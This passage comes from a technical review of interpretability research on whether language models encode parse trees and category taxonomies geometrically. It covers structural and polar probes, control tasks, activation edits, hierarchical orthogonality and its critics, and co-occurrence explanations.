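where σ sets the scale. Unlike distance in the Poincaré ball, this can never exceed 2, so it can't match a tree distance of 5. Even so, it improved UUAS in all six languages that White and colleagues tested, from 58.0 to 62.8 percent in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. (These scores come from the last layer of a multilingual BERT and aren't comparable with the earlier ones.) Its distance correlation in English fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72. The formula is good at separating near from far but poor at measuring how far.

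White and colleagues think their kernel works because it resembles attention, which also weights pairs of words by an exponential. The two formulas would agree up to a constant factor if the transformed vectors all had length 1 and attention used the same matrix for both words, but in practice attention uses two matrices. Still, this is a better argument about the network's own geometry than a comparison of probe scores, because it starts from something the network computes. A probe's designer chooses how to measure the distance between two activations. The gain from hyperbolic distance therefore shows that this distance is useful for extracting parse trees from BERT, but not that BERT's later layers treat the space as curved.

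### Adding direction and type

A structural probe gives "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" the same tree shape, with "chases" between two nouns. The sentences differ in the type of each edge, which marks a noun as subject or object. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed that a network represents these types through angles.

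Their polar probe also learns a single matrix. It treats the difference between two connected words' transformed vectors as an arrow. Its training loss combines the structural probe's loss on distances with a term that pushes arrows for the same type of edge to point the same way and arrows for different types to be at right angles. To label a new edge, the probe compares its arrow with the average arrow for each type. If the arrow points the opposite way to the average, the parent and child are swapped.

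The two parts of the loss cannot both be satisfied exactly. In "the big blue kettle", both adjectives depend on "kettle" through the same type of edge. If both arrows had length 1 and the same direction, "big" and "blue" would land on the same point, even though their tree distance is 2. A Pythagorean embedding avoids this by giving every edge its own direction. In practice, the polar probe matches the structural probe's UUAS despite the compromise.

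Diego-Simón and colleagues also counted the edges for which the polar probe got the attachment, direction and type all correct. At layer 16, it did so for 70.2 percent of edges in BERT-large, 62.9 percent in Llama-2-7B and 60.6 percent in Mistral-7B. Llama-2 and Mistral are text generators from 2023. On Llama-2, the polar probe scored nearly twice as high as the structural probe. Raw differences between activations, with no probe, separated the edge types with a score of 80 percent on a scale where guessing gives 50, and the polar probe reached 95. They suspect that the raw activations do so well because nouns cluster with nouns and verbs with verbs, so the direction from one cluster to the other gives some indication of the edge type. On a network with random weights, the polar probe did no better than guessing.

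### Which sentences fail

A probe's average score on ordinary text can hide systematic mistakes. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked for such mistakes by testing structural and polar probes on the same three models. They trained the probes on ordinary web text, then added 80,000 test sentences generated from templates, which let them vary one feature at a time.

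The probes' accuracy depended most on the distance between words in the sentence. Inserting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on the subject–verb edge by about 40 percentage points once the separation reached three words, though the polar probe declined more slowly than the structural one. Accuracy also fell with depth, and for edges at depth 10 in ordinary text, the probes did about as badly as raw distances between activations.

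The polar probe fails on "The keys to the cabinet are big". It tends to connect the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", which makes the tree wrong. For sentences of this form, wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. The mistake was more common when both nouns were singular or both plural, so that either could have been the subject, and when the verb had the wrong form. In these sentences, the recovered distances don't distinguish the subject from the other noun, though Hewitt and Manning had hoped that tree distances might explain how models choose the right verb.

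Sentences with clauses nested in the middle separate the effects of distance and depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are next to each other, while the shallowest, "mouse" and "moves", are the farthest apart. The probes did better on the inner pair, so distance outweighed depth. In "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", every subject is next to its verb, but accuracy still fell with depth before recovering somewhat at the end of the sentence. How predictable a word was to the model made little difference to accuracy.

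Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, went further by computing a separate score for each of 42 types of edge in newspaper text. These five show the range on BERT-base, with the two linked words in bold:

| Type of edge | Example | Nine in ten span at most | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | **up to** 40 cookies | 1 word | among the best |
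| Passive auxiliary | the tea **was made** | 2 words | among the best |
| Clause as object | I **think** he **needs** cookies | 17 words | middling |
| Loosely joined clause | I **learned** my lesson: don't **forget** the timer | 17 words | among the worst |
| Adverbial clause | they **burned** because I **forgot** them | 17 words | among the worst |

Three quantities account for 74 percent of the variation in scores between types: the average logarithm of the distance between the linked words, the spread of that logarithm, and the diversity of the parent words. A type whose words are typically twice as far apart scores about 17 points lower, with the other two quantities held fixed. A type also scores lower if its parent words are varied and dissimilar in meaning. Vigneaux and colleagues take this as a limit on abstraction, since an abstract representation of a grammatical relation should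 work equally well whichever words it connects.

Adverbial clauses are nearly as common in the training sentences as passive auxiliaries but have far lower scores, so rarity doesn't explain the difference. Distance alone doesn't explain every case either. Clauses used as objects span just as many words as adverbial clauses, but the probe recovers them more often, and its accuracy on them hardly falls with distance.

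The pattern was similar in all five models that Vigneaux and colleagues tested, and larger models didn't have clearer trees. BERT-base had the highest UUAS, at 81.5 percent, while the far larger GPT-J reached 78.3 percent. This may be partly because BERT has access to the whole sentence at once, while GPT-J and other text generators have access only to the words so far. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that BERT also made the "cabinet" mistake somewhat less often.

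*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022) describes probes for the partial trees that a parser would have built by each word of a sentence. For a text generator, these may be a better target than the tree of the finished sentence. The parser keeps the partial trees in a stack. At each step it either joins the top two, choosing which becomes the parent, or moves on to the next word. The probes predict this sequence of steps from the model's activations.

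The failures on distant words may come from the probes rather than the models. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most edges in the training sentences link neighbours, which biases the learned matrix towards nearby words. A linear map would also distort a tree that the model encodes non-linearly. But the model may also represent some sentences badly. Training probes on sentences with more long-range edges would help distinguish these explanations.

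### Has the probe learned to parse?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the random-label control that Barez and colleagues recommend. For parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For parse edges, they randomly assigned each word one of three arbitrary rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe can succeed on these control tasks only by memorising each word's label or rule. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

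| Probe on ELMo, layer 1 | Real task, % | Control task, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parse edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parse edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a single matrix. A parse-edge probe with a hidden layer learned the control task's arbitrary rules slightly better than real grammar, so its 92.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes syntax. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind selectivity, that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74 percent on a part-of-speech control task, which made it look unselective, but a different test had suggested the opposite.

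White and colleagues note that these control tasks don't fit structural probes, because the tasks label single words and a structural probe needs a tree for the whole sentence. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, therefore trained structural probes on BERT-large to predict randomly generated trees. The distance correlation was only 0.24, even on the training sentences, where memorising would help most. With real trees, it was 0.84 on new sentences. Restricting B to a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each dimension lowered the correlation for random trees to 0.22 and left the correlation for real trees essentially unchanged.

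As another strong control, Vigneaux and colleagues applied their probe to a transformer that other researchers had trained entirely on sentences with the words in random order. The probe's UUAS peaked at 9.3 percent on this model, compared with 81.5 percent on BERT-base. In a sentence of 20 words, a tree drawn at random would get about 10 percent of the edges right. The probe and the annotated trees were the same for both models, so neither can explain BERT's score.

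*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) raised a different challenge, about what the scores measure. It compared the structural probe with a simple parser that uses the same matrix B and distance formula but a different training loss. The parser's loss compares the total distance along the edges of the correct tree with the total for the current minimum spanning tree. It is zero once the two trees coincide, whatever the other distances are. On multilingual BERT, the parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The English gain is larger than Chen and colleagues got from hyperbolic distance on any layer, though on different data, and it needed no curvature. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine languages.

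Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer UUAS because it is well established and nobody had shown why distance correlation should matter more. Hewitt and Manning had already conceded that other probes would parse better, but they were testing the stricter hypothesis that the distances between all pairs of words match those in the tree. A network that marked every pair of words only as "near" or "far" could yield a perfect UUAS, even though its distances wouldn't match the tree's beyond immediate neighbours. UUAS can therefore show that the tree is decodable, but distance correlation is better evidence of tree-shaped geometry. For BERT-large, the correlation is 0.86 or 0.87, which is strong but well short of an exact match.

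### Grammar without meaning

A probe could also use the meanings of words as a shortcut. Someone who sees the words "fill", "blue" and "kettle" can guess that the kettle is blue and that it is the thing to fill, without knowing any grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested whether probes rely on such clues. They trained the probes on ordinary sentences, but replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences with invented words that had suitable endings. For example, "fill the blue kettle" might become "blim the sprock tarve", which has the same parse tree.

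Scores fell for all three models. With the simple parser as the probe, UUAS dropped by 15.4 points on average. One baseline ignores the words and always gives the most typical tree for the sentence's length. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over this baseline in distance correlation shrank by about half, from 0.078 to 0.037. The correlation for GPT-2, an early text generator, fell to 0.580, just below the left-to-right chain's 0.584.

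The probes were thus using meaning to some extent. But BERT's UUAS was still 20.4 points above a baseline with only context-free word vectors and word positions, so its probe could recover much of the tree without meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also decline to conclude that the models lack syntax. They had trained the probes on meaningful sentences, where meaning helps, and the probes might have relied on grammar if trained on nonsense. The researchers didn't have enough invented words to try this.

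Diego-Simón and colleagues found that predictability hardly matters, which is somewhat reassuring, but unexpected words still have meanings, unlike invented ones. A comparable test for plans would have to separate a plan's structure from the vocabulary of its steps.

### Changing the tree inside the network

None of these controls can show whether a model uses the tree. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) tested this with sentences that have two valid parse trees. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", BERT has to fill in the gap. The missing word is "were" if she saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "and" begins a new statement about the dog.

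The experiment had four steps:

1. Run BERT up to a chosen layer and take the activations.
2. Choose one of the two trees, and measure how far the probe's output is from it.
3. Change the activations in many small steps to reduce this error, leaving the probe and BERT as they are.
4. Put the changed activations back, run the remaining layers, and see which word BERT predicts.

Editing towards the "were" tree made plural verbs more likely. With the best probe, the increase was statistically significant at layers 6 to 14, among others. Edits also worked as predicted in sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the gap takes a noun or pronoun in one tree and an adverb in the other. Edits based on a depth probe had no consistent effect. No edits reliably changed the answers of a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions, even though the probe found the intended trees in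 its edited activations.

In that last result, the tree seemed to be decodable but unused. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, suggested instead that the model stores the same information more than once. If the probe reads one copy and the model's later layers use another, editing the probe's copy changes nothing. They estimated how much each half of BERT-base's activations reveals about a word's depth in the parse tree. The first half held 2.2 units of information and the second 2.6, but the two together held only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves.

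Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of the activation from the probe at each training step, which forces it to use every copy. Edits based on these probes, including depth probes, had larger effects on the original BERT. The edits also showed that some of the further-trained models use syntax, where the earlier method had found nothing. They also improved a question-answering model's performance by editing its activations towards the right tree.

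This is evidence that BERT uses something the probes measure, because its predictions moved in the direction the chosen tree requires. It is weaker evidence that the part of the activations affecting those predictions is arranged as the simple distance formula assumes. The 2021 edits worked better with probes that had two or three non-linear layers than with Hewitt and Manning's linear probe, and the 2022 study used only non-linear probes. The edits also change activations in many small steps, much as attackers construct inputs that fool a network, so they may alter more than the tree. Tucker and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing only between valid readings of the same sentence.

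All of these interventions used versions of BERT and sentences built from a few templates. Vigneaux and colleagues, who studied models including GPT-2 and GPT-J, wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet proved that language models use the syntactic encoding that structural probes detect.

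## Category taxonomies and right angles between parent and child concepts

A structural probe learns a map that makes distances fit a known tree, whereas research on category taxonomies has concentrated on angles. The best-known result comes from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) assumed that adding a vector for "animal" makes a model more likely to write about animals and changes nothing else. From this they derived hierarchical orthogonality, meaning that the step from a parent concept's vector to a child's is at right angles to the parent's vector. They reported finding these right angles in the unembedding vectors of real language models, but critics replied that the same angles appear for meaningless categories.

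### Why the coordinates matter

A language model's scores for the next token are dot products between unembedding vectors and the final activation, and these scores don't determine the angles between the unembedding vectors. For example, two tokens might have the unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If we double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve the first coordinate of every final activation, the scores and the model's output stay the same, but the two vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53 degrees apart.

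Anyone who wants to measure angles therefore has to choose coordinates first. Park and colleagues want coordinates in which concepts that vary freely of each other, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes, have perpendicular vectors. They estimate these coordinates by whitening, a linear change of coordinates that gives a cloud of vectors equal variance in all directions and no correlations:

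g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − average γ)

Here γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of these vectors across the vocabulary. The final activations undergo the inverse transformation, so the model's probabilities do not change.

The right angles disappeared when Park and colleagues subtracted the average without whitening. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* reports that a different method similarly found no meaningful features in unembedding vectors until they were whitened.

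### From steering to right angles

Park and colleagues define a concept's vector by what happens when it is added to the final activation. It must make the concept more probable without changing the relative probabilities of the choices within it, or affecting any concept that varies independently of it. For example, the vector for "animal" should make the next word more likely to be an animal without changing the relative probabilities of mammals and birds. If it also favoured mammals over birds, it would be a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

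Adding a vector v changes the log-odds between two tokens by v · (g₁ − g₀), where g₁ and g₀ are their whitened unembedding vectors. Adding the "animal" vector must not change the log-odds between "dog" and "cat", since both are animals, so the two words must have the same dot product with it. By the same argument, all animal words share one value, and all other words share a second value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero.

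These shared values give the concept a natural length. Park and colleagues set the length of the "animal" vector to the distance that animal words extend in its direction. Subtracting one concept's vector from another's makes sense only if both have definite lengths.

Now take "mammal" minus "animal". This vector has one dot product with mammal words, another with words for other animals, and zero with everything else. It therefore represents a contrast within the animals, between mammals and the rest. Steering towards "animal" has to leave that contrast unchanged, and in the chosen coordinates this makes the two vectors perpendicular:

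animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

By the same reasoning, the step from "mammal" to "bird" should be perpendicular to both "animal" and the step from "plant" to "animal". Successive steps down one branch, such as "animal" to "mammal" and "mammal" to "dog", should also be perpendicular to each other.

This is a weaker claim than a Pythagorean embedding because it doesn't require the steps to have equal lengths or the steps to two siblings to be perpendicular. A taxonomy could satisfy it perfectly even if squared distances didn't match tree distances.

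By a similar argument, k mutually exclusive sibling categories whose probabilities the model can set freely must form a simplex, a shape with k corners that spans k − 1 dimensions. Three categories form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. If the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on one straight line, moving along it would always change the odds between mammals and birds, so no movement along it could favour fish alone. In a triangle, moving towards "fish" at right angles to the side joining the other two leaves their odds unchanged. The whole taxonomy is then a set of nested simplices, each perpendicular to the vector of the category it divides.

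### Tests on Gemma-2B

Park and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,048-dimensional vectors. They took categories from WordNet and kept those with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories. A category included all the words below it in WordNet, so "dog" counted as both a mammal and an animal. To represent each category as a vector, they looked for a direction along which its words had a large average projection and little spread, then set the vector's length from that average.

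Park and colleagues tested whether such vectors generalize by fitting each one to 70 percent of a category's words and testing it on the rest. According to the theory, members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors to words as a control, the held-out members also scored close to 0.

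They also calculated what steering would do. The table gives average changes in log-odds after adding the vector for the contrast in the first column:

| Vector added | Change in that contrast | Contrast that should stay put | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 | crystal → food | 0.38 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 | athlete → player | −0.15 |

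A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170, while the odds of a reptile word over a mammal word barely change on average. But the effect varies between pairs of words. The standard deviation for mammals and reptiles is 1.2, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile commonly change by a factor of three in either direction.

These figures come from arithmetic on the unembedding vectors, without running the model on any text. The arithmetic is correct for a vector added at the last step, where it changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the model has read. But it can't show whether the model uses that direction when it writes. Park and colleagues also estimated each category's vector from all of its words, including those on which they measured the effect.

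Across the noun categories, a parent's vector was also nearly at a right angle to the step to its child, as predicted, with a cosine close to 0. Results were similar for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. Park and colleagues looked at earlier work linking hierarchies to hyperbolic space but report no such connection in these models. Their whitening method applies only to the final layer, and they leave the geometry of the other layers as an open question.

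### Bleggs and rubes

Critics of the paper's first version reran its code on categories that should not have worked, first groups of emotion words and then five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects. They also kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones. The plots showed much the same right angles and simplices each time.

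An invented taxonomy explains why. Suppose a vocabulary has only six tokens, a to f, and that after whitening their vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles. Declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and d, e and f to be "rubes". Among the bleggs, call a a "lant" and b a "nant". None of this means anything, but the theory's recipe still yields a vector for each category:

- blegg = (a + b + c)/3
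- rube = (d + e + f)/3
- lant = a
- nant = b

To test the right angle between "blegg" and the step from "blegg" to "lant", we need two dot products. "Blegg" with "lant" gives 1/3, because they share only the token a. "Blegg" with itself gives 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. Therefore

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

which is exactly the predicted right angle. The step from "lant" to "nant" is likewise perpendicular to "blegg", and to the step from "blegg" to "rube". (The critics used the plain sum a + b + c for "blegg". With that length the first result would be 1 − 3 = −2, so their example needs the division by three, but their point stands.)

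Gemma's 256,000 token vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions, but random directions in that space are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Whitening also removes much of what the vectors have in common. Invented categories should therefore approximately pass the test in a real model too.

The simplices are even less informative. Four points form a tetrahedron unless they all lie in one plane, which is extremely unlikely in 2,048 dimensions, so almost any four categories will form one.

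The critics' objections based on nonsense categories and random vectors remained a serious problem, but their example of joy and sadness was weaker. They expected opposite emotions to have opposite vectors, and objected that the plot showed a right angle instead. However, the plot did not include an estimated vector for joy. When that vector is included, the cosine between sadness and joy is 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference between the two vectors is 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle.

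### Random parents and shuffled words

The revised version of the paper added three controls. In one, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine between the parent vector and the step from parent to child moved far from 0. Nearly all pairs of vectors in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular, but this alone doesn't make a parent perpendicular to the step towards its child. If one vector points east and another of the same length points north, the step from the tip of the first to the tip of the second points north-west, and its cosine with the first is −0.71.

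The shuffling test was more damaging to the idea that the right angles depend on meaning. Park and colleagues randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors but kept the word lists, and the right angles between parents and children remained. As with the bleggs, the overlap between the lists is enough to produce them. Every word in the child category is also in the parent category, so the child's words contribute to both vectors. For random vectors, the parent's dot product with the child then equals its dot product with itself, which makes the parent vector perpendicular to the difference between the two.

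In the remaining control, Park and colleagues weakened that overlap by estimating each category's vector from a separate random sample of 70 percent of its words. A parent's sample then no longer contained all the words in its child's sample. The cosine fell to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 with the real ones.

The drop is about as large as one would expect from sampling. If word vectors are random and each category's vector is the average of its sample, the cosine should be about −0.24 when the child has half as many words as the parent, and −0.19 when it has a third as many. The parent's average includes random contributions from words missing from the child's sample, and with shuffled vectors the average consists only of random contributions. Real animal words share a direction, so two different samples of them give nearly the same "animal" vector, and the missing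 words matter much less.

Arithmetic explains part of the result even for real words. Suppose a parent's vector is the average of its words, which is close to what Park and colleagues use, and its children divide those words between them. The children's positions along the parent's direction must then average to the parent's own. If "drink" splits evenly into hot and cold drinks, hot drinks might lie 1.2 times as far along the "drink" vector as drinks in general, and cold drinks 0.8 times as far. Neither step from parent to child would be at a right angle to the parent's vector, but the two deviations would cancel. An average cosine near 0 over many children is therefore weak evidence. Finding that each child's step is near a right angle is more informative, because it means that hot drinks and cold drinks count equally as drinks.

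The best-supported finding is that a direction fitted to some of a category's words also separates the held-out words from the rest of the vocabulary. Shuffling destroys this effect. "Mammal" and "bird" also have similar vectors because both contain the "animal" component, and cosines between categories broadly follow their distance in WordNet. Shuffling removes the similarity between siblings but keeps it between parents and children, which still share words. The final layer's geometry therefore reflects the taxonomy to some extent. Right angles alone are poor evidence of a taxonomy because any made-up set of nested word lists tends to produce them, so nobody could find an unknown hierarchy by searching only for right angles.

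The geometry also doesn't have to reflect anything specific to language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* reports the same near-right angles in a model fitted only to how often words occur together.

### From child to parent across layers

Sakata and colleagues studied activations in the middle layers of four language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, instead of the fixed unembedding vectors. They used their method, linear hierarchical encoding, to look for a linear map from a child concept at an earlier layer to its parent at a later one, but the method doesn't test for right angles.

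Take the text "Tokyo is part of", which the model should continue with "Japan". The method has four steps:

1. Record the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" at an earlier layer, and the average activation over the tokens of "Japan" at a later layer.
2. Measure how small changes to the first would alter the second as the model runs. This gives a linear approximation of the model's own computation, parent ≈ W · child + b.
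3. Average W and b over many pairs at the same level of the same taxonomy.
4. Run the averaged map backwards from "Japan", keeping only its strongest directions. The result is a vector for "part of Japan" in the layer where the model represents the child.

To decode a child's parent, Sakata and colleagues choose the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with the child's activation. To steer the model, they subtract the old parent's vector from the child's activation and add a new parent's, at every layer. Steering succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

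They learned the maps from some branches of each taxonomy and tested them on others. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They included only facts that the model already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. Results for two of the models were:

| Taxonomy | Llama 3.1 8B: decoded, % | Steered, % | Qwen3 14B: decoded, % | Steered, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
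| Places | 70 | 65 | 76 | 55 |
| People | 88 | 64 | 85 | 25 |
| Organisations | 96 | 52 | 90 | 46 |
| Organisms | 75 | 53 | 80 | 12 |
| Research topics | 53 | 12 | 58 | 12 |

Two controls support these figures. Across the four models, shuffling the parent labels within a level cut decoding from 74–84 percent to below 2 percent, so the vectors do more than separate general concepts from specific ones. On Llama, steering with random vectors of the same size worked about once in 700 attempts.

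In Qwen3 14B, a parent concept is often easy to decode but hard to change. For organisms, decoding works in 80 percent of cases, while steering works in only 12 percent. The model might compute its answer from a different copy of the information, as BERT seems to do with syntax, or the linear approximation might miss the part that affects the answer.

The vectors that control behaviour also differ between subjects. On Llama, a single map for all five taxonomies and all levels decoded 66 percent of parents, compared with 75 percent for separate maps, but steering with it succeeded only 36 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent. When Sakata and colleagues learned a map on one taxonomy and tried it on another, decoding often still worked fairly well, but steering almost never worked for some pairs of taxonomies. The model therefore seems to have no general "parent" direction that can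 be reused across all taxonomies. A map learned from places may not help much in changing beliefs about animals, and may help even less with plans.

The arrangements within these separate sets of directions may still be alike. Sakata and colleagues compared them using persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point and records when clusters merge and when loops appear or vanish. Two clouds of points with similar records have similar shapes, even if they lie in different places and represent different things. The average difference between two taxonomies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a taxonomy and a comparison set made from random vectors or ordinary text. This is evidence that the taxonomies have similar shapes, but it doesn't establish that those shapes are trees.

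### Does an edit carry up the tree?

If a model's concepts form a tree, steering a concept to a new parent should also give it that parent's ancestors. If we steer the model to place Tokyo in France, it should also place Tokyo in Western Europe and in Europe. If we move Tokyo to China, its region and continent should stay the same. Sakata and colleagues changed only the direct parent and then asked the model about each ancestor separately.

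In one successful case, they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia as its region, and Africa to Asia as its continent, although the edit had used only the vectors for the two countries. The success rates for places on Llama 3.1 8B were:

| New parent | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
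| In another region of the same continent | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| On another continent | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

The rates at which ancestors stayed unchanged should be read with caution, since an edit that does nothing would also leave them unchanged. A simpler method, which uses the average activation of each parent's children as its vector, left slightly more ancestors unchanged than linear hierarchical encoding did, but it changed far fewer of those that should have changed. Linear hierarchical encoding made the required changes more often than either of two simpler methods, but across all the taxonomies it still made them in only 30 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the model.

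The bottom row of the table is hard to reconcile with a model that works up the tree, inferring the continent from the country. In such a model, the continent should not change more often than the country, yet it changed in 63 percent of cases and the country in only 30 percent. More likely, the vector for "part of Morocco" also contains much of what African places have in common, so adding it leads the model to treat a city as African even when it doesn't place the city in Morocco. This would fit a geometry in which each child contains its parent's component, as Park and colleagues propose. It would not mean that the model stores a chain of links and follows them, and Sakata and colleagues do not claim that it does.

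### Right angles in the middle layers

It is harder to say whether right angles appear in the middle layers, partly because a concept has no fixed vector there. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about a thousand words in short prompts that emphasized different aspects of each word, such as its category or the feelings it evokes. They measured how each prompt moved the word's activation relative to a neutral prompt. No common direction explained more than 15 percent of the variation in these movements, and abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones.

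The relations between concepts were more stable. Words that were close together or moved alike in one model tended to do the same in the others, across 23 models. Hu and colleagues did not test whether these relations follow a hierarchy, but their results suggest that any taxonomy is more likely to lie in the relations between concepts than in fixed positions, and that one vector per concept leaves out a lot.

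Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, looked for right angles directly. They studied 44 models, 25 trained on images and 19 on text, and represented each WordNet concept by the average whitened activation of its members. These are the average cosines, with an unrelated concept in the parent's place as a control:

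| Cosine between | True parent | Unrelated concept |
|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Step to the child and parent | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| Steps to two siblings | −0.30 | 0.73 |

The pattern held at every layer. It fits hierarchical orthogonality but not a Pythagorean embedding, because the steps from a parent to its children point partly in opposite directions. If the steps are equally long, a cosine of −0.30 between them makes the squared distance between two siblings 2.6 times the squared distance between parent and child, instead of the 2 times that a Pythagorean embedding would give.

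The control has the same weakness as Park's random parents. Any two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give −0.71, so the control doesn't rule out averaging as the source of the 0.00. If a parent's members include its children's, the steps will be at right angles on average, as with the hot and cold drinks. They will also tend to point away from one another, because steps outward from an average must cancel out. Shang and colleagues report that the cosines for individual pairs are spread symmetrically around zero, which is what averaging would produce.

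Their comparison between models doesn't have this problem. After a single rotation aligned two language models, the step from one concept to another in the first model had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the same step in the second. Between an image model and a language model the average was 0.49, and between untrained networks it was near zero. If this also holds for hierarchies, researchers could use a taxonomy mapped in one model to help find the same taxonomy in another.

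Mathematical categories allow a cleaner test of the right angles because they have exact definitions. Every group is a monoid, for instance, but some monoids are not groups. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, had a language model write separate texts about each of 97 mathematical structures, so that a parent's texts did not include its children's. Using the estimator from Park's paper, Gangloff did not find the predicted right angles between a parent and the step to its child.

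Small samples may partly explain this. Each concept had at most 90 texts, and in a whitened space with thousands of dimensions, chance differences between two small collections can outweigh what they share. But Gangloff also tried plain averages without whitening, measuring how far a child's texts lie along its parent's vector compared with the parent's own texts. A right angle corresponds to a ratio of 1, which the theory predicts for every ancestor, however distant. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 0.76 for direct parents, 0.42 for ancestors three steps away and 0.26 at five steps. Structures that were not ancestors scored about as high at the same distance. The vectors thus reflected how close two concepts were in the hierarchy, but not which of them included the other. Simple word statistics from the same texts gave the same pattern.

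The direction of the hierarchy could not be recovered from the angles between two concepts' average vectors, but it could be decoded linearly from the activation at the end of a statement that mentioned both. Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true statements of the form "x is a c" from false ones, and tested it on structures it had not seen in training. The hardest cases were near misses, such as a non-abelian group, in which the order of operations matters, described as abelian. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, the probe scored about 0.85 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on one with 32 billion.

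## Why taxonomies produce this geometry

Language models' vectors partly reflect category taxonomies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, attribute this to the tendency of words that are close together in a taxonomy to occur near each other in text. On their account, this tendency is enough to arrange vectors like a tree, whether or not anything in the model uses the hierarchy.

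### Closeness in text

Nava and Wyart counted how often pairs of nouns occur near each other in English Wikipedia. If a pair occurs together R times as often as chance would predict, its score is 2(R − 1)/(R + 1). The score is 0 at chance level and cannot exceed 2.

They then compared the scores with distances in WordNet. The average score falls roughly exponentially with tree distance d, and the best-fitting curve is

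f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d)

| Tree distance | Score on the curve | Equivalent R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a word and itself) | 1.97 | 120 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The first row is high because a word used once in a passage is likely to come up again. The curve describes the average, and individual pairs deviate from it. Nava and Wyart also found that scores fall with distance even among pairs whose common ancestors have the same depth, so the decline doesn't merely reflect how specific a pair's common ancestor is.

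Word2vec, an older method, gives each word a single vector and learns only from which words occur near each other. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors is roughly equal to their score. If the score depends only on tree distance, so does the dot product, and the tree therefore determines the overall shape formed by the vectors.

### Swapping two branches

Nava and Wyart illustrate this with a seven-node tree, the same shape as the tea tree. The root, "organism", has two children, "plant" and "animal". The children of "plant" are "flower" and "tree", and the children of "animal" are "bird" and "fish".

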